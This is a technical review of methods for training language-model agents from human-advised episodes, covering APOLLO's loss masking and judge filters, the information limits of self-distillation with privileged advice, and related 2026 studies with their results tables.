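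*LatentGym* (2026) gives a related reason for annotators to hold back some information. It trained models on sequences of related tasks with automatic feedback between them. Models trained with the fullest feedback lost about half a point of reward when they later received less, while models trained with less feedback from the start maintained their performance. The experiment varied how much information the models received, not how general it was, so it supports the guideline only indirectly.

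A direct test would start when an annotator notices an error. The researchers would save a snapshot of the episode, and the annotator would write a message at each of the four levels before seeing the effect of any of them, so that every message rests on the same diagnosis. The researchers would then continue the episode from the snapshot five times, once with each message and once with none. For the rest of the task, each copy that received a message would keep getting advice at the same level as that message.

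They would then train five copies of one model, each on the same number of actions from a different condition's episodes. They would test the models without guidance on the original tasks, new tasks in the same framework, and tasks in a framework none of them had seen. If the guideline is right, pasting the file should rescue the most episodes and teach the least about new tasks, especially in the unfamiliar framework.

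One complication is that general advice might rescue fewer episodes, so a model trained on them would see more failures. To address this, the researchers could repeat the comparison using only the errors from which every guided copy recovered. The test would also need a lot of compute. At the full time limits, one pass through APOLLO's 18 training tasks takes about 4,400 GPU-hours, so five full passes would take about 22,000, not counting the training of the five models. Branching from snapshots partway through would reduce the total, and a first version could use shorter tasks.

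### What must the adviser know that the agent does not?

Advice at any level is useful only if the agent didn't already know it and wouldn't have thought of it. Fu and colleagues assumed that their annotators had better research judgement than the agent. They call Claude Sonnet 4 an amateur researcher, whose weaknesses include impatience, bad memory and inexperience, and describe the human adviser as relatively professional. They expect this arrangement to last "for a long time", until multi-model systems are better than the most professional human at discovering problems and giving advice. They do not report how well the annotators would have done the tasks alone.

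A year later, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared models with human experts in *TasteVal* on eight AI research problems, including curating training data and fine-tuning models. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before starting. To separate research judgement from programming skill, they let each expert or model decide which experiments to run and what to conclude, while the same coding agent carried out the work. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on one GPU.

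The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Being twice as efficient means reaching the same score in half the computing time. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

These results support Fu and colleagues' assumption about the model they used, but not their expectation that it would continue to hold. Claude Opus 4.5, a newer and stronger model than Sonnet 4, scored only 0.14 on the four problems for which Jaffe and Sherburn give a separate figure, meaning that the best expert needed about a seventh as much computing time. People who were good at research probably did have better judgement than the agents of 2025, but developers can no longer assume that they have better judgement than the best models of late 2026.

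But an adviser doesn't have to be better than the agent at the whole task. Someone who chooses experiments less efficiently might still notice a mistake the agent missed. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test this, since the experts and the models worked separately and the experts were not allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments. A study of guidance would need to compare a model working alone with the same model working while an expert watches.

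The problems also suited models because each had a clear, fast measure of progress. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, two models' efficiency fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant and no experts attempted this version. Real research often lacks a clear score, so an adviser who knows what the developer wants could be more useful there.

Originality is a less convincing reason to keep people involved. None of the 540 final submissions sampled from models contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did the experts' submissions. People may still have an advantage in choosing which problem to work on, which *TasteVal* does not measure. *rTaste* (2026) found current agents better suited to taking the obvious next steps from a paper than to moving beyond it, though it had no human group for comparison.

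The transcripts suggest more specifically what an adviser could add. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. It also rarely abandoned an idea while an experiment was running, and usually cancelled a run only when it found a bug.

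This is almost the reverse of the fault that ruined the ten-hour training run. An annotator in 2025 had good reason to teach patience, but the same advice might make a model like Fable 5.1 slower to give up on a bad idea. It would probably gain more from advice such as "run it again with another seed before you believe that improvement". Models may also develop some of the right habits without an adviser. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote down the results it expected and the conditions under which it would stop. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 per cent, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no improvement.

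## Which steps of a guided episode does the model learn from?

The record of a guided episode contains the agent's good actions and mistakes, the environment's replies, and the person's advice. Developers usually leave the environment's replies out of the loss, as recommended in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning. In APOLLO, the person's messages arrive attached to the results of actions, so they are left out too.

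Developers mask the agent's mistakes, which means they keep a bad action in the training text but don't compute the loss on it.

### The masked loss

Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, train small agents to analyse satellite data. In slightly simplified notation, their loss is

L(θ) = − Σ_t m_t Σ_k log P_θ(a_{t,k} | c_t, a_{t,<k})

The outer sum runs over the steps of the episode and the inner sum over the tokens of each action. c_t is the context before action t. The mask m_t is 1 if the developers keep the action and 0 if they drop it, so a dropped action adds nothing to the loss.

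A masked action and the error it caused stay in the context of later actions, so the model practises recovering from the mistake without being trained to make it. Ouyang and colleagues keep both in the context because a small model trained only on flawless records gets no such practice.

Suppose the advice about the ten-hour training run arrives slightly too late. An invented episode of six steps might look like this:

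| Step | Action | What comes back | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens `dataset_info.json` | The file's contents | Yes |
| 2 | Starts training with a misspelt dataset name | An error: no such dataset | No, because an error followed |
| 3 | Starts training with the right name | A log showing ten hours to go | Yes |
| 4 | Kills the run to try something simpler | Confirmation, with a person's message: "You have twenty-one hours. Start it again and leave it alone." | No, because it contradicts the message |
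| 5 | Starts the run again | A log showing ten hours to go | Yes |
| 6 | Sleeps for six hours | A log showing four hours to go | Yes |

The total loss is the sum of the losses on actions 1, 3, 5 and 6. When the model learns action 5, its context includes the misspelt name, the killed run and the person's message.

Masking action 4 stops training from making the model more likely to kill a run, but it does not make the model less likely to do so, as a negative score in reinforcement learning would. The kept actions show how to restart a run after a person objects and then wait, but not what the agent should have done at step 4, where it went wrong. If the message had arrived one step earlier, the agent would probably have slept at step 4, and the record would contain a good action at the point where an agent working alone is likely to fail.

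Other methods put a good action there deliberately. *InT*, which works on mathematics, has the model write a replacement for its first wrong step, then trains it on everything up to and including the replacement. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for coding agents. It restores a snapshot of a failed attempt and has the model write a new turn, with reasoning and tool calls, to replace the old one. In both cases the correction is an action that the model can learn to produce, unlike a message from a person.

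*InT* also found that leaving out the steps after the correction worked better. The trained model solved 202 of 235 problems at least once when the training text stopped at the corrected step, but only 111 when it continued to the answer. The *InT* researchers suspect that training on complete solutions makes a model explore less during the reinforcement learning that follows. This may not apply to APOLLO, which trains on the later steps but has no reinforcement learning stage. Leaving out the later steps of a 30-hour episode would also discard most of the work. Still, the *InT* result suggests that correct steps can be poor training material.

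### APOLLO's two filters

Fu and colleagues use fixed rules and a model judge to decide which actions to mask. The rules mask any action whose result contains an error message. The judge is a language model that reads the record after the episode and returns "true" or "false" for each step. This hindsight lets it catch mistakes that cause no error, such as killing a healthy run. Fu and colleagues prompt the judge to drop actions that came before a person's message and conflict with it.

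The error rule is easy to apply, but an error message does not always mean that the action was bad. When an agent runs a test to reproduce a bug, the test is supposed to fail. *SWE-Lego* (2026), which trains agents to fix software bugs, masks actions followed by errors but makes an exception for reproducing bugs and running tests. Masking raised the share of bugs fixed from 40.2 to 42.2 per cent for a model with 8 billion weights and from 50.4 to 52.6 per cent for one with 32 billion. Fu and colleagues describe no such exception, so APOLLO may discard some sensible debugging, although the judge's prompt lists systematic debugging as something to keep.

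The filters seem to have helped APOLLO too, since a model trained without them averaged 18.46 instead of 21.86. But its training left out both the rules and the judge, so the result can't show how much of the difference came from comparing actions with the person's messages.

Fu and colleagues also remove the agent's reasoning from the trajectories. If the advice led Claude to compare the time a run needed with the time left, that comparison was missing from GLM-4.5's training data. The data still included the call to "sleep", but GLM-4.5 had to learn when to make one from the surrounding logs and messages.

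### A second route for human expertise

The judge's prompt gives nine reasons to drop a step, and only one concerns the person's messages. Several of the others are technical preferences that an annotator might have sent as advice. The judge should drop a step if the agent writes a new script when the task already provides one, or edits a file that it did not inspect in the step before. It should also drop steps whose training runs leave some of the eight GPUs idle, or whose code generates text with the transformers library instead of vLLM, which is built to run language models quickly.

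The people who ran APOLLO taught GLM-4.5 both by advising Claude during the episodes and by deciding which of Claude's actions were worth copying, so it is hard to tell whether a particular habit came from the advice. For example, Fu and colleagues report that the trained model waited patiently for long jobs, while the original GLM-4.5 waited 30 or 60 seconds at a time and killed one job while it was still loading vLLM. The annotators may well have taught this. But the judge was also instructed that it is essential to keep "sleep" actions while a model is training, so the filter would have favoured waiting whatever the annotators wrote.

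The comparison model was trained without human interaction, but its training data also went through loss masking, presumably with the same prompt. On one task, it still used transformers instead of vLLM and took 31 hours. Fu and colleagues blame Claude's poor decisions, but the judge should have masked those. A likelier explanation is that masking can only remove examples. If Claude rarely chose vLLM by itself, the unguided episodes would have contained few good examples to keep, and GLM-4.5 would have kept its earlier behaviour. An annotator's message can add the missing example by getting Claude to use vLLM.

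If this is right, the effects of the messages and the filter depend on each other, and measuring either alone would be misleading. Fu and colleagues trained models with both, with messages only and with the filter only. Adding a model trained on unguided, unfiltered episodes would show whether the messages help more when the filter is also used. It would also help to rerun the judge with only the rule about the person's messages in its prompt, without the advice about libraries and GPUs.

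The judge's instructions require that every action it keeps "Must demonstrate autonomous problem-solving rather than following user directions", which seems to work against the whole method. In the six-step example, the agent restarts the run because a person told it to. A judge that took this requirement literally would drop action 5, and perhaps action 6, leaving almost nothing that the advice had produced. A judge that gave more weight to the instruction to consider the person's input would keep both.

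A more sensible reading of the line is that it favours general advice. If an annotator dictates the contents of `dataset_info.json`, the agent only copies them, and the judge should drop that step. If the annotator tells the agent to read the framework's readme, the agent still has to work out what to write, and the judge can keep the result as the agent's own work. On this reading, the filter enforces the guideline given to the annotators. But Fu and colleagues do not report how often the judge dropped a step that followed a message, a figure that would show which reading matches its decisions.

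### Learning to write the summaries

APOLLO also trains the model to summarise its own record. Each time Claude summarised the older half of an episode, Fu and colleagues saved two training texts. The first was the record from just before the summary, and they computed the loss on its kept actions. The second contained the summary, and they computed the loss only on the summary. They saved the final stretch of the episode as another text for training on actions.

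An episode therefore yields one more action text than it does summary texts. To balance them, Fu and colleagues repeated each action text 7 times and each summary text 10 times. An episode with two summaries then gives 21 action texts and 20 summary texts, but an episode with one summary gives 14 and 10. With this repetition, the model trains on each action text 7 times in a single pass through the data, which makes details of the 18 training tasks easier to memorise.

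Training on summaries could affect how well the model retains advice. Salle and colleagues found that summaries often lose instructions about how to work. If Claude left a person's advice out of a summary, training on that summary teaches GLM-4.5 to leave out the same kind of advice.

### Training with advice and working without it

Even a perfect filter leaves a gap between training and use. Claude chose many of the kept actions with a person's advice in its context, and that advice stays in the context when GLM-4.5 learns to reproduce them. Training therefore raises the probability of an action given the situation and the advice, P(a | c, g), but the deployed agent will have no adviser and will need a high probability given the situation alone, P(a | c).

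A model learns less from seeing an agent follow advice if it already follows advice well, because the loss on the agent's actions is smaller. Suppose GLM-4.5 gives "sleep" a probability of 0.9 when a message tells it to wait. The loss on that action is only about 0.1, so training hardly changes the weights. Without the message, the probability might be 0.1 and the loss about 2.3.

The size of the gap can vary. An agent with the remaining time and the progress log in its context can work out that it should wait, so training could teach it to respond to those instead of to the message. But it can't work out that Qwen2.5-VL-7B needs a template named `qwen2_vl` unless it has read the documentation. Advice also accounts for less of what the agent does as an episode continues. Fifty steps after a message, the agent is mostly responding to its current files and results, and what it does then may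 be useful to an agent that never had any advice.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Trail*, tested the gap directly, although their advice came from models and not from people. They collected 1,500 attempts at fixing software bugs under each of several conditions and trained the same 124-billion-weight model on each set. They then tested it without advice on two benchmarks of new bugs, three times per condition:

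| Training text | SWE-bench Multilingual (% fixed) | SWE-bench Pro (% fixed) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts without advice | 63.33 | 41.22 |
| Attempts with lessons from earlier tries at the same bug, left in the text | 62.00 | 38.44 |
| Attempts with a reviewer's advice, left in the text | 64.56 | 41.63 |
| The same reviewed attempts, with the advice removed | 63.00 | 42.23 |

The lessons from earlier tries made the trained model worse, as one would expect if it had come to rely on information it no longer received. The reviewer's advice did not make the model worse, and removing that advice from the text afterwards helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs on the same data, which sometimes gave results more than three points apart.

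Deleting the advice is therefore not a reliable solution. Li and colleagues point out that the agent had already acted on it, so the remaining text may contain decisions without the information that justified them. In the six-step example, deleting the message would leave an agent that kills a run and immediately restarts it for no visible reason. Ouyang and colleagues also delete the hints their teacher model received, and hope the student will learn the strategy from the actions and the environment's feedback.

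Unlike APOLLO, the reviewer experiment by Li and colleagues placed the retained advice inside the agent's own turn, just before its reasoning. If the loss covered that text, the model would have learned to write advice to itself and then follow it, which could explain why leaving the advice in did no harm. GLM-4.5 could not have learned to do this from APOLLO's data, because the loss never covers the person's messages.

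### Claude's mistakes and GLM-4.5's

The messages and filters dealt with Claude Sonnet 4's errors, not GLM-4.5's. If GLM-4.5 tends to make a mistake that Claude never makes, the record contains no correction of it and no example of recovering from it. The annotator's effort is also partly wasted when Claude makes a mistake that GLM-4.5 would not.

Both models tended to act too soon, so advice to wait could help GLM-4.5 even though it was meant for Claude. The two models are less likely to share a specific error, such as a wrong file path or a misremembered setting.

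Another model's actions are also generally harder to learn from. *InT* measured how probable different kinds of training text were under a model before training it. The model's own attempts with one corrected step were the most probable, ahead of another model's reasoning and written reference solutions, and training on them gave the best results. The researchers caution that this is only a correlation, but it suggests that GLM-4.5 might have learned more if the annotators had advised GLM-4.5 itself. DAgger, an older method, uses the same idea and collects corrections in the situations that the learner's own actions lead to.

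## How can an agent learn to act as advised when the advice is gone?

A model trained on guided episodes with the messages left in the text practises following advice. Self-distillation instead trains it to act as advised without seeing the advice. Developers run the same model as a teacher with the advice in its context and as a student without it, and train the student to choose each action about as often as the teacher does. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes this as a way of "compiling away" the need for feedback.

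The teacher and the student are the same model, or nearly so. The teacher's only advantage is the extra text it receives, which researchers call privileged information. The content of that text determines how much of the advantage the student can acquire.

### The limit on imitation

Take one context c, and suppose that different pieces of advice g could accompany it, each with probability P(g | c). The teacher chooses action a with probability q(a | c, g). The student doesn't see g, so it must use a single rule, p(a | c), for all of them. Its average log loss is

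L = − Σ_g P(g | c) Σ_a q(a | c, g) log p(a | c)

Since p does not depend on g, we can average over the advice first:

L = − Σ_a q̄(a | c) log p(a | c), where q̄(a | c) = Σ_g P(g | c) q(a | c, g)

Here q̄ is the teacher's average behaviour over all the advice that could have come with this context. Log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so the best possible student has p = q̄.

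Even this student has some loss left, equal to the entropy of q̄, which measures how unpredictable the averaged action is. Part of that entropy comes from the teacher's own variation and would remain even if the student saw the advice. Subtracting that part leaves

H(A | c) − H(A | c, G) = I(A; G | c)

This is the conditional mutual information between the action and the advice, given the context. It measures how much more predictable the action becomes when someone who already has the context also sees the advice. It does not depend on the student's weights, so training the student cannot reduce it.

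*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves this result for a teacher that sees a written solution, and *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same leftover term. Before language-model agents, *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) had already shown that a student of a better-informed teacher can end up acting at random in many situations.

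### Two pieces of advice about a template

Suppose an agent has to choose between two templates, A and B. Each is right for half of the training tasks, nothing in the context shows which, and the annotator names the right one. The teacher always follows the annotator, so it picks each template half the time. The student doesn't see the advice, so it can do no better than give each template a probability of one half. Its loss on this choice is then 0.69 nats, or one bit. If A were right for nine tasks in ten, the lowest possible loss would fall to about 0.47 bits, but the student still couldn't tell which tasks needed B.

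Suppose the annotator writes "Read the readme first" instead. The teacher opens the readme whichever template is right, so the student can copy that action exactly. The readme shows which template to use, and the student now has the same text in its context, so it can copy the next action exactly too. Following the advice takes one extra action, but the agent can repeat the whole procedure without an adviser.

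This is the clearest argument for the general guidance that APOLLO's annotators were encouraged to give. *PAST* (2026) gives a starker example, in which a student learns nothing from a perfect teacher. A model has to write a string of zeros and ones, and succeeds if all the digits are the same. The untrained student picks each digit at random, so with ten digits it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher is given a digit that the student can't see and writes it in every position, so it always succeeds. But that digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the student has written so far, so on average the teacher favours neither as the next digit. The student already chooses between them equally, so training leaves it unchanged.

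Yet the student could solve the task by simply repeating its first digit. A teacher that followed this rule would use only what the student can see, so the student could learn the rule perfectly.

### What the argument assumes

Advice need not be general to survive. The loss depends on whether the advice varies between situations that look the same to the student. The template name `qwen2_vl` is specific, but it never varies in this way, because the task description gives the model and the framework that determine it. The mutual information is therefore zero, and the student can memorise the name.

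*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) cites a study in which self-distillation worked when the privileged information was a rule shared across inputs, such as a system prompt, but failed when it was specific to one input, such as the answer to one problem. The project found a similar pattern in its own advisor model, and based the case-specific parts of the advice on facts already stated in the input.

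General advice can also carry hidden information in its timing. Suppose annotators write "Read the readme first" only when they know that a framework has unusual requirements, and the context doesn't show which frameworks do. If they write it half the time, the best imitation is to read the readme half the time, and the student again loses one bit. A developer would probably prefer an agent that always reads it, since an unnecessary read takes minutes and a badly formatted dataset can waste a whole run. The formula doesn't account for how serious each mistake is, because it measures only how closely the student copies the teacher.

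A loss of zero also means only that a student could learn the behaviour, not that it will.

The calculation averages over all the advice that could accompany a context, but a training set may contain only one example of that advice. With 18 training tasks, a large model could memorise which template went with which task. Its training loss could then fall well below the limit, but its answers on a new task would still be guesses. Yang and colleagues saw a related failure when they trained a model on visual reasoning problems, with solutions in the teacher's context. Accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 training steps and then declined, while the model increasingly referred to a solution it could not see. One answer included the phrase "the reference solution says 'No'" and began to cast doubt on its own calculation. Yang and colleagues argue that training first pulls the student towards the teacher's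 average behaviour, and that the quirks of individual solutions dominate once it gets there.

Imitation also can't teach a student to look for something the teacher already has. A teacher that has been told the template has no reason to open the readme, so it never demonstrates this. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) studied this problem with images. The teacher saw a close-up in which the relevant detail filled 68 per cent of its visual input, compared with 1.1 per cent of the student's. The close-up raised the untrained model's accuracy from 50.6 to 77.2 per cent, but imitation could not teach the student to obtain that view and suppressed its tool calls.

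The advice that works best during an episode may therefore be the hardest to learn from. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) analysed this trade-off for language-model agents. As an expert uses more privileged information, it performs better, but its behaviour becomes harder for the learner to reproduce.

### Learning from a user's next message

In a chat, the user's next message often shows what was wrong with the last reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used these messages as the teacher's extra text. They take a reply that has already been written and compute the probability of each token twice. The first time, the model sees only the conversation up to that point. The second time, it also sees the user's follow-up, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. The difference is the token's advantage, which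 sets how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

A = log p(token | history, follow-up) − log p(token | history)

If a token's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.06, its advantage is log(0.06 / 0.6) = log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the advantage is about +1.1.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers YES and then adds that water is wet. The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Given that complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so training makes it less likely to produce them. The user doesn't say which words were wrong, but comparing the probabilities with and without the complaint identifies them.

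Unlike APOLLO's masking, this method makes a bad action less likely. If an agent killed a healthy training run and a person objected, the tokens of the "kill" command would probably get negative advantages.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of the WildChat collection of real user chats, selected for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for revision. These yielded about 50,000 replies with follow-ups. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the replies, so the models in training were learning from other models' mistakes, as GLM-4.5 did in APOLLO. The results for two models were as follows:

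| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Qwen3-4B, before → after | Qwen3-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Whether a judge prefers the answers | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | Maths and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | Writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
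| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

The only clear decline was in maths and coding, where the smaller model fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that weaker models are less able to interpret a follow-up. Two models from the Olmo family gained less than two points on every benchmark.

The choice of conversations mattered too. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen WildChat conversations, its AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7 and its maths and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Training Qwen3-4B to reproduce the replies directly halved its AlpacaEval score, from 37.9 to 18.9, so the replies themselves were not what helped.

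All of this comes from chat, where the models wrote single replies without using tools and each follow-up came right after the reply it concerned. In a 30-hour agent episode, a person may instead object to something the agent did fifty steps earlier.

The same study shows that a model can learn a preference that appears nowhere in its context. With a simulated user who always wanted concise, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, the trained model beat the original in more than 85 per cent of comparisons after 50 interactions. One user's taste stays the same from chat to chat, so the model can learn it as a rule that applies to every chat. If half the users wanted casual replies and half wanted formal ones, and the model had no way to tell them apart, it could learn only a mixture.

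### Did the extra text cause the gain?

Beating the untrained model does not prove that the student learned from the privileged information. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) tested this on maths problems by comparing teachers that saw a reference, ranging from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace, with one that saw none.

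A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters made much of its gain without any reference. By the end of training, the full trace had added only about 0.6 points, which was within the noise. A polished solution added 1.3 points, though the evidence for this was weaker after correcting for the six kinds of reference tested. Even training with the answer to a different problem improved the model.

The teacher in these experiments also had the advantage of running in a mode that reasons at length, while the student's practice answers came from a mode that responds directly. The student may mostly have been learning to use reasoning ability it already had. However, a second model family, SmolLM3, did gain two points from the full trace halfway through training, so references can sometimes help.

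Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a partial check for chat. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27\*4?", the advantages of the email's tokens were close to zero. Unrelated messages had little effect on individual replies, but the researchers did not train a whole model on them. For guided agents, a good control would be to shuffle the annotators' messages between tasks before training. If the model improved just as much, the content of the advice could not explain the improvement.

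### OpenClaw-RL

Real replies often mix a correction with thanks, complaints and new requests. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, have a judge model separate the useful part. Their system trains an agent while people are using it, in these steps:

1. The agent acts, and the user replies or a tool returns a result.
2. The judge votes several times on whether the action was good, bad or neither, and the majority vote becomes a reward of +1, −1 or 0.
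3. If the reply contains a meaningful correction, the judge rewrites it as a short hint. "You should have checked the file first" yields a hint, but "thanks, looks good" yields only a reward.
4. The system adds the hint to the agent's original prompt, and computes what the hinted model would have thought of each token in the agent's original response.
5. Training moves the unhinted model towards the hinted one and applies the reward in the same update.

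A hint can show which tokens should change, whereas a reward applies equally to the whole response. But many replies don't contain a hint, and a reward is available after every scored turn, so the two signals complement each other.

A poor hint can change the model's predictions so much that training becomes unstable. The judge therefore writes several candidates, and the system keeps the one that changes the model's likely next tokens the least. At each position in the response, the system lists the four most likely tokens with the hint and the four most likely without it, then counts how many appear in both lists. If one hint gives overlaps of 4, 3 and 3 at three positions and another gives 2, 1 and 2, the system keeps the first. An empty hint would get a perfect score, so the method relies on the judge to reject empty hints beforehand.

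The system also clips the change in log-probability, to between −1 and +1 in the main experiment. A token whose probability fell from 0.6 to 0.06 would count as −1 instead of −2.3. In a separate experiment with tool use, half of the responses reached the length limit by the end of training when changes were not clipped, compared with a fifth when they were.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on three users simulated by a language model. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look as if AI had written them, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. No user mentioned their preference in the opening message. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first reply satisfied the user three sessions in a row.

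| Method | Average sessions, three users sharing one model | Average sessions, one model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Hints and reward | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Reward only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory tool that leaves the weights alone | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Hints helped when the researchers combined them with the reward, but learning from hints alone was slow. The quality of the hints also mattered. With a larger model, choosing hints at random from the candidates took 16.1 sessions, no better than the 15.8 for reward alone, while choosing them by overlap took about 12.5. When each user had a separate model, the memory tool did as well as training.

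The agent's first reply came before any feedback in that session, so this does test acting without advice. But the preferences were very easy to learn, much easier than learning when to stop a training run. They never changed, and simple checks could detect them: no bold text or numbered lists for the student, at least 100 tokens for the assistant, and phrases such as "well done!" for the teacher. The sharing result also fits the information limit, because the opening message showed whether the task was homework, grading or commenting, and so which preference applied.

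### Why a full demonstration can make an agent worse

If a short hint helps, a complete record of a successful episode might seem even better. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, found the opposite. They trained agents on simulated customer service for a shop and on a simulated shopping site, and varied only what the teacher saw while it scored the student's actions. They also tested the shop agent on airline customer service, for which it had no training. Success rates for a model with four billion weights were:

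| What the teacher saw | Retail (%) | Airline (%) | Shopping site (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.2 | 12.0 | 21.8 |
| A full successful trajectory for the task | 22.5 | 8.5 | 17.4 |
| The result of the current action | 30.4 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| A short diagnosis of the current turn, with its result and the final outcome | 34.9 | 19.6 | 68.8 |
| No teacher: GRPO on final outcomes | 33.2 | 17.8 | 65.0 |

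Training with the full trajectory made the agent worse than no training on all three benchmarks. A 30-billion-parameter model also got worse, falling from 33.6 to 26.1 per cent on retail. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the teacher rewarding the student for matching the demonstration even when the student was in a different situation. For example, if a demonstration includes an order lookup on its fourth turn, the teacher may favour that action even when the student has not yet found out who the customer is.

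Longer demonstrations may make the problem worse. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) found that, on maths problems, a teacher became much less reliable as its privileged text grew longer, even when that text was a correct solution.

In HINT, Liu and colleagues' alternative, a reflector (by default the agent's own model) reads the record of the finished episode and its outcome, then writes a short diagnosis of each turn. It may include a corrected action, or write nothing when it has nothing useful to add. The teacher then scores the student's original action, seeing only that turn's diagnosis, the action's immediate result and the final outcome. The teacher therefore benefits from hindsight without seeing a later sequence of actions to copy.

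In one episode, the agent needed to identify a customer. Instead of asking for the customer's name, it made one up, called a search tool and got the error "user not found". The teacher's disagreement with the agent fell mostly on the made-up name when it saw only the error, but on the choice to call that tool when it had the diagnosis. Across all turns with the wrong tool, the diagnosis raised the share of the teacher's disagreement that fell on the tool's name from 2.2 to 37.6 per cent.

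With the diagnosis alone, the agent reached 33.9 per cent on retail, only one point below the full method, even though many diagnoses were flawed. One of the researchers checked 75 of them and judged 59 per cent correct, 9 per cent partly correct, and the rest wrong or too empty to use. When the team instead fine-tuned the agent to produce the corrected actions, it reached only 29.1 per cent. Fine-tuning trains the agent to reproduce even the wrong corrections, whereas a wrong diagnosis only shifts the teacher's probabilities at one turn. This tolerance of errors would be useful in guided episodes, because human advice is sometimes wrong too.

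HINT did only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning on retail, but it needed one attempt per task instead of eight and about half the GPU time. The demonstration results come from a single training run for each combination of benchmark and model size, although the decline appeared in all six runs. A model wrote all the diagnoses, so the experiment doesn't show how well a person's would work.

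### When demonstrations do help

In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model demonstrations showing a stronger model's actions but not its reasoning. On the same retail benchmark and a travel-planning one, the resulting agents beat agents trained the usual way, by fine-tuning on the stronger model's trajectories and then applying reinforcement learning.

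Penaloza and colleagues kept the task's own reward in the objective, so the student gained nothing by copying an action that led to failure. Their main method also trained the teacher to use the demonstration well and penalised it for straying too far from what the student would do. They had found that untrained models often use such information poorly. Liu and colleagues used neither safeguard. A demonstration therefore seems riskiest when the student is trained only to match the teacher.

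In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation for mathematics, Robert and Qader (2026) propose that privileged text is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see at test time. They borrow the idea from robotics, where a driving agent with only a camera learned successfully from one that had been given the exact layout of the road scene. The student wasn't given the layout but could work it out from the camera image.

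Robert and Qader also describe a comparison by Yu and colleagues, in which a stronger model taught a weaker one. The student scored 63.0 on an exam benchmark when the teacher had no privileged information, 59.5 when the teacher saw the final answer, and 71.3 when the teacher saw hints about the steps but the student still had to carry them out. The difference between seeing the answer and seeing hints resembles the difference between naming the template and telling the agent to read the readme.

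Some agent developers already write hints this way. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) prompts a model to extract strategies that apply to new tasks, and not to memorise object names, locations, answers or exact action sequences unless they represent a general rule. The prompt is close to APOLLO's guideline, but is addressed to a model.

### Learning what to do instead

A model can learn to avoid a mistake without learning the right action. *PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed this in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating an egg. A program can work out the shortest way to finish each chore, so the researchers could identify which actions set the agent back.

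When an eight-billion-parameter model was trained by ordinary self-distillation, the median probability of its original mistakes fell from 0.999 to below 0.00001, but the probability of the right action stayed below 1 per cent at every one of these turns. The overall failure rate fell from 79 to 56 per cent, while the rate of failures that followed such a mistake barely changed, from 51 to 49 per cent. This kind of self-distillation adjusts responses that the model has already produced, and those responses hardly ever included the right action.

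PIVOTOPD adds a second exercise, in which a larger model names a good action for the next few turns after the mistake and the hinted student writes a response that leads to it. The system carries out that response in a copy of the environment, then trains the student to produce the same response without the hint. On ALFWorld, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way beat the best of 13 other methods by 5.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the method raised another model's success rate by 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 for ordinary distillation.

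Developers could use APOLLO's kept actions for the same purpose, since training against "kill" would not by itself teach an agent to sleep.

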